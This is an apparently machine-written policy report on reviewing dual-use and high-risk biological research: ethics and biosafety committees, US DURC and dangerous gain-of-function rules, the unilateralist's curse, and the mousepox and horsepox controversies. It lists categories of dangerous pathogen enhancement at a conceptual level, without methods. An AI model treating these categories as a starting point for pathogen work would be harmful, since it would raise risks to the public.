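# Review of dual-use and high-risk research, and whether a project's size changes the scrutiny it gets

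## What dual-use and high-risk research are, and what it means to review them

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Most of the rules about it come from the life sciences, where scientists and governments have spent some fifty years building committees that review risky work before it starts, while it is under way and before it is published. People worried about other risky research, especially AI, now see those committees as a possible model. Some also worry that the most expensive and most admired projects are reviewed too leniently.

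In the best-known example, a team in Australia wanted to control wild mice with a virus that would make them infertile. They worked with mousepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. One altered version proved much deadlier than the original. It killed 60 per cent of the mice it infected, even mice from a naturally resistant strain, and it killed vaccinated mice that had been fully protected against ordinary mousepox. The team had not been trying to get around a vaccine, but the fear was that somebody else would try the same thing with smallpox.

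The researchers saw the difficulty and asked colleagues in Canberra whether they should submit the paper at all. They sent it to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000. The reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse, and the paper came out in February 2001. Critics then called it a road map for terrorists and said that the journal should have rejected it, or at least cut the methods section. The editor-in-chief reviewed the decision and stood by it. A US committee under Gerald Fink also supported publication when it examined the case in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report. The committee argued that the techniques were already in the literature, that specialists could have predicted the effect, and that publication warned others to prepare defences. The last two reasons conflict slightly, because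 a warning is less necessary when the result is easier to predict.

### Terms that overlap

Nearly all work on infectious disease is dual-use to some degree. The Fink report points out that the great majority of experiments on dangerous bacteria and viruses are meant to find out what makes them dangerous. That knowledge is useful to both doctors and attackers. Because the dual-use label fits most of microbiology, it doesn't help a committee decide which studies need its time. From 2012 until July 2026, US policy therefore singled out a subset of dual-use life-science research, called dual-use research of concern (DURC), for special oversight. A study likely to leave a deadly pathogen resistant to the drug that cures it would have been a natural candidate for DURC, unlike a study of how a common gut bacterium clings to the intestine, which is dual-use only in a loose sense.

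"Gain-of-function research" is a less precise term because it has two meanings, which Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) distinguish in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. In routine molecular biology, it covers standard techniques for altering an organism's genes, which virologists have used for decades to learn what those genes do. In this broad sense, a bacterium altered to make human insulin has gained a function, and such work raises little concern. The much narrower meaning covers only experiments that deliberately make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Public debate since Covid-19 has tended to confuse the two.

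The current American term, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, is an attempt to define the second meaning precisely. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines it as work on a biological agent in which researchers seek, achieve or substantially risk one of seven listed outcomes, and which could have significant negative consequences for society. An experiment that could let a lethal animal virus infect people would be an example.

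High-risk research is an even wider category. In this report, it means research that could seriously harm people outside the project, whether through accident, misuse or publication. Funders often use the phrase differently, for projects that will probably fail. High-risk research need not be dual-use. A laboratory that tests vaccines against a live epidemic strain endangers its town if the strain escapes, even if an attacker would learn nothing from the results. A drug trial that endangers only its volunteers is not high-risk in this sense, however great the danger.

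The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information need not come from research. For example, knowledge of when a family will be out is hazardous to the family if a burglar learns it. Dual-use research also carries risks that are not information hazards, since a thief could do harm with a stolen vial of virus without reading any papers.

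Bostrom divided the category further, and some of his distinctions bear on the mousepox dispute. A data hazard is specific information that could be used to do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a skilled person could develop alone, as the knowledge that a nuclear bomb is possible once was. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially dangerous possibility that is already public, which shortens an adversary's search through the countless ways to do harm.

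If Bostrom is right, the Fink committee's point that the methods were already in print only partly answers the critics. But the critics also add to the risk when they publicly call a paper a road map for terrorists, because they draw attention to it. Bostrom catalogued kinds of hazard but did not estimate how common or serious each one is. Reviewers can therefore use his argument to ask whether drawing attention to published material adds risk, but they need other evidence to answer that.

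### Four kinds of harm, and a kind of review for each

A research project can harm its human subjects, or harm its workers and their neighbours by accident. It can also harm the public if someone steals or misuses what it produces, or acts on what it publishes. Different scandals and scares brought these harms to notice at different times, and a separate kind of review grew up around each.

Ethics review came first, and it protects research participants. After the Second World War, the court at the Nuremberg trials needed standards for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. This led to *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, a list of ten principles. Under the first, the voluntary consent of the human subject is "absolutely essential", and consent counts only if the person is free from force, fraud and pressure and knows enough about the experiment to decide.

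The United States had abuses of its own. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers observed the untreated disease in poor, rural Black men, and kept effective treatment from them long after it was generally available. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 and so created a national commission to work out the ethics of research on people. The commission set out three principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979):

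- respect for persons, which in practice requires informed consent;
- beneficence, which requires an assessment of risks and benefits;
- justice, which requires fairness in who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

Those principles are still the basis of the human-subject regulations of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) apply them to particular projects.

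An IRB focuses on the risks a study poses to its human subjects. The Belmont commission knew that research can also harm families and society at large, but wrote that risks to the immediate subject would normally carry special weight. The mousepox experiment had no human subjects, so an IRB would have had no reason to review it.

Biosafety review deals with accidents. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that someone might create a dangerous microbe, by mistake or on purpose. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 for the recombinant-DNA work it paid for. The guidelines require an institution with NIH money for such work to have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which checks whether the facilities, training and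 precautions suit the experiment. By the time of the Fink report, about 400 IBCs had registered with NIH. The original fear had also faded. The committee that wrote the report knew of no reported case of disease from a recombinant microbe, and NIH had exempted most recombinant-DNA experiments from its guidelines.

Biosecurity review is concerned with misuse. An unlocked freezer full of virus samples is a biosecurity problem because someone may steal them. Biosafety problems often involve the same room. If the freezer's seal is broken, for example, something may leak.

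The anthrax letters of 2001 made the second problem urgent. Congress responded with laws on who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and how laboratories must secure them. The Fink report identified what was still missing. Existing rules might keep workers and their surroundings safe, but they did not cover the misuse of tools and knowledge. No national or international body had the authority to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. The committee therefore named seven classes of "experiments of concern", which it wanted informed scientists to discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. They were experiments that would:

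- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
- help a microbe escape diagnosis or detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted IBCs to review these experiments first and refer the hard cases to a national committee at NIH. It also called for a new advisory board on biosecurity. That board was created and, according to Gillum and colleagues, helped establish the label DURC, which the government wrote into policies in 2012 and 2014.

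The Fink committee wanted research "of concern" to be discussed, not forbidden. The mousepox result belongs in the first class on the committee's list, yet the committee thought the team was right to do the work and publish it. Most of the seven classes reappear in some form among the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, but that policy bars federal funding for research that meets its definition.

Review at publication is the loosest of the four. The Fink committee wanted journals to govern themselves, and it pointed to a February 2003 statement on the subject by a group of editors. It was wary of anything stronger because scientists check one another's work by reading the methods, and they would have to take a paper without them on trust. By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, its authors may also have described the findings at meetings and to colleagues, which was one reason the committee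 put the first review at the proposal stage.

### Attention, scrutiny and size

Scrutiny means review that could change or stop a project. It differs from attention, and a project can get a lot of one and very little of the other. In 2002 a team under Eckard Wimmer reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus synthetically. Newspapers suggested that terrorists now had a recipe, and a congressman, Dave Weldon, introduced an unsuccessful resolution in the House of Representatives criticising the journal's decision to publish. Many scientists saw neither a novel discovery nor a threat, because biologists had known since 1981 that the general principle worked. All this attention came after the experiment was finished and the paper published, so it could not change either. The mousepox paper had a similar history, except that its authors had sought advice first.

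Requiring every institution to have a biosafety committee does not guarantee that anyone reads the proposals. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), many universities declined to share their committees' minutes with a critic named Edward Hammond, and some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond called the situation "an absolute joke". He was not a neutral observer, and a university that withholds its minutes may still have a diligent committee. But Gillum and colleagues cite research by Gray and Silbey which found that compliance with such rules can be substantive or merely symbolic, and that hierarchy and personal relationships within the institution often determine which.

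Any study of whether big projects escape scrutiny needs to distinguish scale from prestige. Scale is a project's cost, staff and physical or computing size, while prestige is the standing of its people or institution. They often go together, but a Nobel laureate may run a small project with two assistants, and a huge, routine sequencing contract may carry little prestige. Evidence about one therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other. For example, Gillum and colleagues cite a finding by Basbug and others that senior scientists with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements. This is evidence about prestige, and a large budget might have a quite different effect.

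How one measures scrutiny also matters. Suppose a committee spends two hours on a small project and twenty on a large one that could do a hundred times as much harm. The large project got ten times as much scrutiny in absolute terms, but only a tenth as much relative to its risk. Two people could therefore look at the same records and disagree about whether large projects get too little scrutiny. Hours are a crude measure, though, because what matters is whether the committee could and would have said no.

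A short review can still be adequate. Minutes from NIH (2026) describe a biosafety committee's discussion of a routine project with human stem cells. The committee went through the training, gloves and eye protection that the work required, then the questions about dual use. The answer to every question was no, and the committee agreed that there was nothing to worry about. That is very little scrutiny, but probably enough for the risk.

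The relative measure is closer to the Belmont commission's view that reviewers should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification where subjects face a significant risk of serious impairment. It is also harder to use, because it needs an estimate of the risk, and the commission expected reviewers to have numbers only rarely. The commission also warned that people who call something "high risk" often leave unclear how much they mean the chance of harm and how much its severity. An even chance of a sprained wrist and a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic can both be labeled high risk, but they need very different reviews.

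## Why researchers are not left to decide alone

The researcher who plans an experiment usually understands it better than any committee will, so taking the final decision away from her requires a good reason. The usual argument is that the harm would fall on people who did not agree to it, that the researcher gains from going ahead, and that when many people can act separately, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Each of these premises can be true without the others, and they support somewhat different kinds of review.

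### Who bears the harm and who gains

The first premise extends the Nuremberg Code's rule on consent from an experiment's participants to other people it could harm. A volunteer in a drug trial can hear the risks and refuse, but nobody asks the neighbours of a virus laboratory for their consent, and nobody could ask everyone whom an escaped virus might reach. An outside reviewer is a poor substitute for their consent, but is at least independent of the researcher who wants to do the experiment.

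On its own, this premise supports only the conclusion that people who impose a risk on others shouldn't be the sole judges of how much is acceptable. Drivers, for example, put strangers at risk without asking them, but they don't set their own speed limits. Requiring approval in advance is easier to justify when the harm would be very large and irreversible, as it would be in an epidemic.

The second premise is that researchers have a personal incentive to continue. A scientist may get a paper, a grant or a promotion from completing a striking experiment, but none of these from abandoning it. She would also suffer in an epidemic, but she would share that harm with billions of people, while the credit for the paper would be hers. This can affect even an honest scientist's judgement. The remedy is a reviewer with nothing to gain from the project. Such reviewers can be hard to find, because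 the people who understand the work best tend to be in the same field. The same problem arises when physicists review the safety of particle colliders.

### The unilateralist's curse

The third premise would hold even if every researcher were selfless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can act alone to take a step that would affect everyone. Each member estimates the step's value and takes it if they think it would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the step is harmful overall, one member who badly overestimates its value is enough to make it happen, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

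One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and Austin thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

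Suppose nine research groups could each carry out the same harmful experiment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all nine hold back is 0.9^9, or about 39 per cent, so there is about a 61 per cent chance that at least one group does the experiment.

If the groups vote instead, and the experiment needs the support of at least five of the nine, a harmful one goes ahead only if five or more groups make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 0.09 per cent. Letting any single group veto the experiment would stop nearly all harmful experiments, but many good ones too. If each group also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good experiment to be harmful, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the vetoes of the permanent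 members of the UN Security Council.

| Rule for the nine groups | Harmful experiment goes ahead | Good experiment is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act | 61% | one in a billion |
| A majority must agree | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Any group may veto | one in a billion | 61% |

The majority rule looks so good only because the groups' errors are independent. Suppose all nine groups rely on the same faulty safety study, so that they are either all right or all wrong. The harmful experiment then has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead under every rule.

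Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared mistake that misleads all nine groups, and each group makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total error rate to 10 per cent. A majority then approves the harmful experiment about 5 per cent of the time, more than fifty times as often as with independent errors. If any one group may act alone, the chance that the experiment goes ahead falls from 61 to about 42 per cent, because the groups' mistakes now tend to coincide. A large committee whose members all trained in the same discipline may therefore be only a little more reliable than one of its members. Bostrom and colleagues similarly expect majority voting to reduce bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

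The same arithmetic applies to local review. If each of the nine groups answers to its own committee, and each committee wrongly approves the experiment 10 per cent of the time, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one will approve it. Cutting each committee's error rate to 2 per cent would lower that chance to 17 per cent, which is still worse than the 10 per cent chance with a single committee whose decision binds all nine groups. National laws have the same weakness, because the country with the most favourable view of an experiment is the most likely to allow it.

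In principle, researchers could correct for the unilateralist's curse by themselves. Each could ask what the experiment would be worth if everyone else able to do it had decided against it, and raise her standard accordingly. In one version of the model, with four people, each should act only if the benefit she estimates is larger than the typical error in such estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise objects to the idea that all decision-makers are inherently subject to the curse. But to make the correction, a researcher would need to know roughly how many others could act and how often they go wrong, and Bostrom's group doubts that real people can usually do this calculation.

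### The horsepox synthesis

By the summer of 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people and is probably extinct in nature. But it is related to the smallpox virus, which is supposed to survive only in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to recreate.

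Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the project because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) put the price of the DNA at about $100,000. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* gave the same figure "plus labor".

The horsepox project did pass several reviews. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) wrote that they had obtained a legal review and all the institutional approvals they needed, and that four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. Evans had also told the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2015 that he was discussing a possible contract with a company interested in synthesising a poxvirus. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading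 journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

However, the agencies and journals considered the paper only after the virus had been made. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argued that an independent group from several disciplines should have weighed the risks and benefits before the work began. No rule required this, because the synthesis fell outside both American and Canadian oversight of dual-use research. The American rules then applied only to institutions with federal money for life-science research, and Tonix had none when it commissioned the work.

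An outside reviewer might first have asked whether the team needed to make the virus at all. NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample, and that Evans had traced it there in 2014. Yet the published paper described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation". Evans told NPR that the CDC would have supplied the virus for research, but he worried that a forgotten restriction might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, said he hadn't known about the sample and wouldn't have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had.

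This is good evidence for the second premise, because the project had a commercial reason to prefer the riskier route and nobody independent had to decide whether that reason was good enough. If regulators licensed the vaccine, Tonix could also receive a government voucher for faster drug review, which it could sell to another company, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans said he would not profit personally from sales of a vaccine, though he worked as a consultant for Tonix.

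It is less clear that the experiment illustrates the third premise. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked whether it was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that should be left alone. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who heard Evans announce the result at a WHO meeting in November 2016, called it "a unilateral act". But to show the curse was at work, one would need to know that other capable laboratories had considered the experiment and declined. Lederman's account suggests inattention more than excessive optimism. He said success had seemed so unlikely that the team perhaps spent less time on the implications than people might think.

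Publication fits the curse better, because one willing journal was enough. At least one of the journals that rejected the paper had mentioned biosecurity. At *PLOS One*, a panel of about seven people discussed it by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts, and everyone who gave an opinion favoured publication. The chairman, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well. "Everyone in the pox virus community pretty much knows everyone else," he told NPR. The panel's opinions may therefore not have been very independent, which would make their agreement weaker evidence in favour of publishing.

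Noyce and Evans defended the work by arguing that talented scientists didn't need their paper as a blueprint, because much of the relevant knowledge was already in print, and that less skilled people would lack the training and facilities to use it. They also expected the technology to help with vaccines and cancer treatments. They thought governments should control dangerous products, not the techniques behind them. Canada, for example, already makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus.

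Some specialists agreed with them about the risk. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning, but he was not a disinterested judge, since Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, identified him as the paper's academic editor. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, also concluded that such work would remain technically difficult after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. But Endy said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, held that the paper had lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that its benefits did not justify this.

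The authors' first defence is also hard to reconcile with their claim that horsepox was the largest virus anyone had yet assembled. Even an expert who learned no new technique from the paper learned that horsepox could be assembled, a kind of risk Bostrom had called an idea hazard. Koblentz also questioned the benefits, pointing out that newer smallpox vaccines already avoided the heart problems that Tonix hoped to avoid, and that the US government had no interest in funding a new type. Evans himself told NPR that, depending on the day, he could argue either side of whether horsepox would make a better vaccine.

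A prior review might not have stopped the project. Reviewers might have accepted the argument about future medicines, but they might also have told the team to try the CDC's sample first.

### The case for leaving scientists alone

The best-known argument for scientific autonomy comes from *The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching what the others have fitted and looking for the next piece to add. If a single authority directed them all, the group could do no more than one person could. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," Polanyi wrote, and he thought central direction would likewise bring science almost to a standstill.

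He added that nobody can foresee where research will lead. In January 1945 Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If even they could not foresee a use that was only months away, a committee has little hope of predicting the uses of basic research decades ahead.

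That is a good argument against reviewing all of science for possible misuse, but a much weaker one against reviewing work whose dangers are already visible. Evans told the WHO that his result "was a stark demonstration that this could also be done with variola virus", the virus that causes smallpox. Polanyi was also opposing planners who wanted to steer research towards useful ends, whereas a committee that stops one dangerous experiment leaves scientists free to choose among all the others.

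Polanyi, too, thought scientists should be subject to some authority. He wanted other scientists to judge their work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. He admitted that they would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, but accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks. Defenders of safety review can make a similar argument about the good experiments that a committee will sometimes block. But none of Polanyi's standards covers harm to outsiders, and rewarding originality may encourage a scientist to do what her colleagues have avoided.

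Another objection is that many advances came from people who defied the opinion of their time. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession in its case against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have done some good by counteracting that deference. This benefit may be smaller now that science rewards independence. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not count good and bad unilateral acts, so the historical question remains open.

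Delay is a more immediate harm. Noyce and Evans compare the risks of their field with the roughly half a million malaria deaths in a single year. If a review delays an effective malaria vaccine by six months, people will die who would otherwise have lived. The usual reply is that a committee can reverse a refusal, but nobody can recall a published method or an escaped virus. That justifies some delay where the possible harm is irreversible and very large, but not making a hundred ordinary projects wait because one is dangerous.

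Finally, committees may have bad incentives of their own. A committee that approves an experiment will clearly be to blame if it causes an outbreak, but if the committee blocks one that would have led to a cure, probably nobody will ever find out. Reviewers who want to protect themselves therefore have a reason to refuse too often, and a rule that lets any one of them veto a project makes this worse.

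Reviewers can also be biased toward approval. *PLOS One*'s panel approved the horsepox paper, and one member said that the letters urging the journal not to publish, which he saw only days beforehand, wouldn't have changed his mind. Reviewers from the same field may hope to use the technique themselves or expect the applicant to review their own work next year. Majority voting, members from outside the field, and a written estimate of what the public stands to lose from each refusal would reduce both biases. Critics could later compare the estimate with what other laboratories achieved.

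## What brings a project under review

A committee can stop only the projects that reach it, so the rules for referring projects matter a great deal. Most use one or more of four triggers: the organism involved, what the experiment might do to it, who funds the work, and whether it involves human subjects. American policy on high-risk biological research has combined the first three in several ways since 2012, and every version has had gaps.

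### Lists of dangerous agents

The simplest trigger is a list of dangerous agents. Two 2002 laws led the United States to register everyone, including private companies, who holds "select agents", which are viruses, bacteria and toxins that could severely threaten public health or farming. In 2023, 226 organisations and 8,599 people were registered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). But the programme does much less to identify experiments whose results might be dangerous.

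The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) listed 15 agents and toxins, including the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola, and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily. To count as dual use research of concern (DURC), a project had to involve at least one of each, and the agency funding it had to judge that someone could directly misuse the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. A second policy, released in 2014, required universities and other institutions to look for such projects too.

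A list is easy to apply because a biologist knows whether she works with Ebola virus. However, the 15 agents listed in the DURC policies did not include mousepox, horsepox or any coronavirus. If an American university had repeated the mousepox experiment in 2016, the policies would not have required a review.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for comments on whether the list was too short. According to its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), OSTP received 18 replies on expanding the scope. Eleven favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a wider one. One commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research that would have one of the seven effects. OSTP kept the list because many institutions had never done this kind of review, and promised to reconsider once they had some experience.

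NIH's biosafety guidelines have a different gap. Growing an unmodified bacterium doesn't bring a laboratory under them, even if the bacterium causes serious disease. Many institutions ask their biosafety committees to review such work anyway, and in August 2026 NIH proposed to require it. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the guidelines and cover all biohazards, which, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), include unmodified agents that cause human disease. The public can comment until 19 October.

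### From agents to outcomes

Review can instead depend on what an experiment might produce, regardless of the organism it starts with. HHS's 2017 framework did this. It required a special review before the department funded work expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", which roughly meant a germ that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness, and that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent. No other department set up such a process.

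An outcome test needs a baseline, and people who accept the same laboratory results can disagree about which baseline to use. In one project that NIH funded in 2014, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology altered a bat coronavirus and found that the altered virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the project should have fallen under a funding pause announced that year, and later under the 2017 framework. Others replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the work had not made it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that neither policy applied.

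The 2017 framework also left out pathogens that spread easily but kill few of the people they infect. Covid-19 showed that such pathogens can still cause many deaths. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that government advisers wanted to extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, and the 2024 policy covered pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe disease".

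That policy merged the two earlier systems. Its Category 1 extended DURC oversight to every select agent and, according to a guide from the University of Georgia, to other microbes in the higher risk groups of the NIH guidelines. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new rules covered more experiments than before but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new rules were clearer than the old guidance and gave them an A minus.

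The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to revise or replace it, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The order defined dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as research that could have significant societal consequences and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. The July 2026 policy widens that definition.

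| Policy | Agents covered | Outcomes covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven kinds of experiment | Risk assessment and safeguards; the agency could refuse money |
| HHS framework, 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Special review before HHS funding |
| Merged policy, 2024 | Select agents and other hazardous microbes (Category 1); any potential pandemic pathogen (Category 2) | DURC experiments (Category 1); enhanced pandemic potential (Category 2) | Review by the institution and funding agency, with department review for some Category 2 work |
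| High-risk research policy, 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, if the consequences could be serious enough | No federal money for DGOF; national review for potential DGOF |

### The July 2026 definition

The U.S. Government now refuses to fund DGOF research, even where a listed outcome is only a "substantial risk" and not the aim. The seven outcomes are:

1. making the agent's harmful effects worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules);
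2. disrupting helpful immunity to the agent, or a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
7. generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

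Nearly all of this comes from the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. But in that policy, the second item exempted work with a clinical or agricultural justification, and the seventh applied only to agents on the list. The new policy drops both limits and the list itself. This is roughly what the lone commenter proposed before the 2014 policy, except that the commenter wanted these projects reviewed, and the new policy denies many of them federal money.

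"Biological agent" here covers any microbe or infectious material that can harm a living organism or spoil food, so bread mould qualifies. A virus that infects only bacteria does too, because a bacterium is a living organism. Researchers who hope to treat infections with such viruses sometimes change which bacteria the viruses attack, and that alters the host range, the fifth outcome. The government presumably doesn't want to stop this work. It is outside the ban because it doesn't meet the second half of the definition, the test of significant negative societal consequences.

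The policy defines these consequences as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or another critical area. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and "substantially" is not much more precise than "significant".

The effects can also include an information hazard. The mousepox experiment produced the first two outcomes, but the deaths of laboratory mice are not a societal catastrophe. To decide whether the policy applied, a reviewer would first have to judge how much the published result would help an attacker, the question that divided the Fink committee and its critics.

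The policy separates DGOF from potential DGOF, which is research that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. DGOF gets no federal money. An agency may fund potential DGOF, but only after the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a new national board, has considered whether it is DGOF. The applicant's safety plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF takes place. Under the 2017 framework, researchers could win approval to enhance a pandemic pathogen by showing that the benefits justified the work and the laboratory could do it safely. Applicants to the new board must show that their project will not involve DGOF.

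The boundary depends on probability. Under the policy, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and not if they think it possible but highly unlikely. DGOF requires a "substantial risk", a term the policy doesn't define. Suppose experts put the chance that a study will produce a drug-resistant strain at 5 per cent. One university might call that chance non-trivial and send the study for review, while another might call it substantial and abandon the application.

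A government summary, ASPR's *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, makes the problem worse by describing DGOF as research that will "seek, achieve, or have the potential to result in" the outcomes. Under that wording, nearly everything the policy allows after review would count as forbidden.

### Is the definition too broad?

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected to the policy the day after its release. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF "ambiguous as written", and warned that stopping the work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. It also pointed to the high penalties, under which an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal grants and its eligibility for new life-science money for up to five years. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued in CIDRAP's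 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into preventing and treating disease.

When it announced the policy, the U.S. Government had already said that "a single, clear standard" would replace several complex and subjective policies, that it did not intend to impede basic or applied research, and that researchers could still develop medical defences against bioterrorism. These assurances ease ASM's fear of an overall ban, but a researcher can't tell from them whether the policy covers her own experiment. Agency guidance due in November might make that clear.

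NIH's suspensions under the 2025 order give ASM's complaint some support. *Science* reported that NIH had suspended 40 projects it associated with DGOF, about half of which involved tuberculosis (Chinese translation in 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that antibiotics can treat it. Some other suspended projects studied antibodies without working directly with a pathogen, and such studies seem unlikely to lead to any of the seven outcomes. The critics' argument about tuberculosis is weaker if an experiment might make the bacterium resistant to those antibiotics.

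NIH made these choices before the 2026 definition existed, but they still apply for now. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects on hold until the agency sets out its own requirements.

Supporters have a reasonable case for broad wording. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), a virologist's commentary, praises the policy for leaving grey areas to case-by-case oversight, because no lists could cover everything biology might turn up. The horsepox synthesis, for example, fits the seventh outcome fairly well, although a sceptic could question, given the CDC's sample, whether the virus was really extinct.

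A broad trigger is less of a burden if a quick, sensible review follows. It does much more harm if researchers avoid a subject altogether because a mistake could lose their university its grants. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist, pointed out in the *Science* report that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce. Lipsitch, who wanted tougher rules, said that the possible ways of applying this rule "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in an extract reprinted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. That is probably the fairest assessment until the agencies publish their guidance.

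### Designs that exist only on a computer

The 2026 policy does not prohibit a team from using an AI model to design a more transmissible virus and posting the genetic sequence online, as long as the team does not make the virus. Purely computational research is outside the ban, even when it designs "novel forms of biological agents", unless it involves one of the foreign countries, institutions or people that the government calls entities of concern. If the team asked for federal money to build the virus, the policy would apply.

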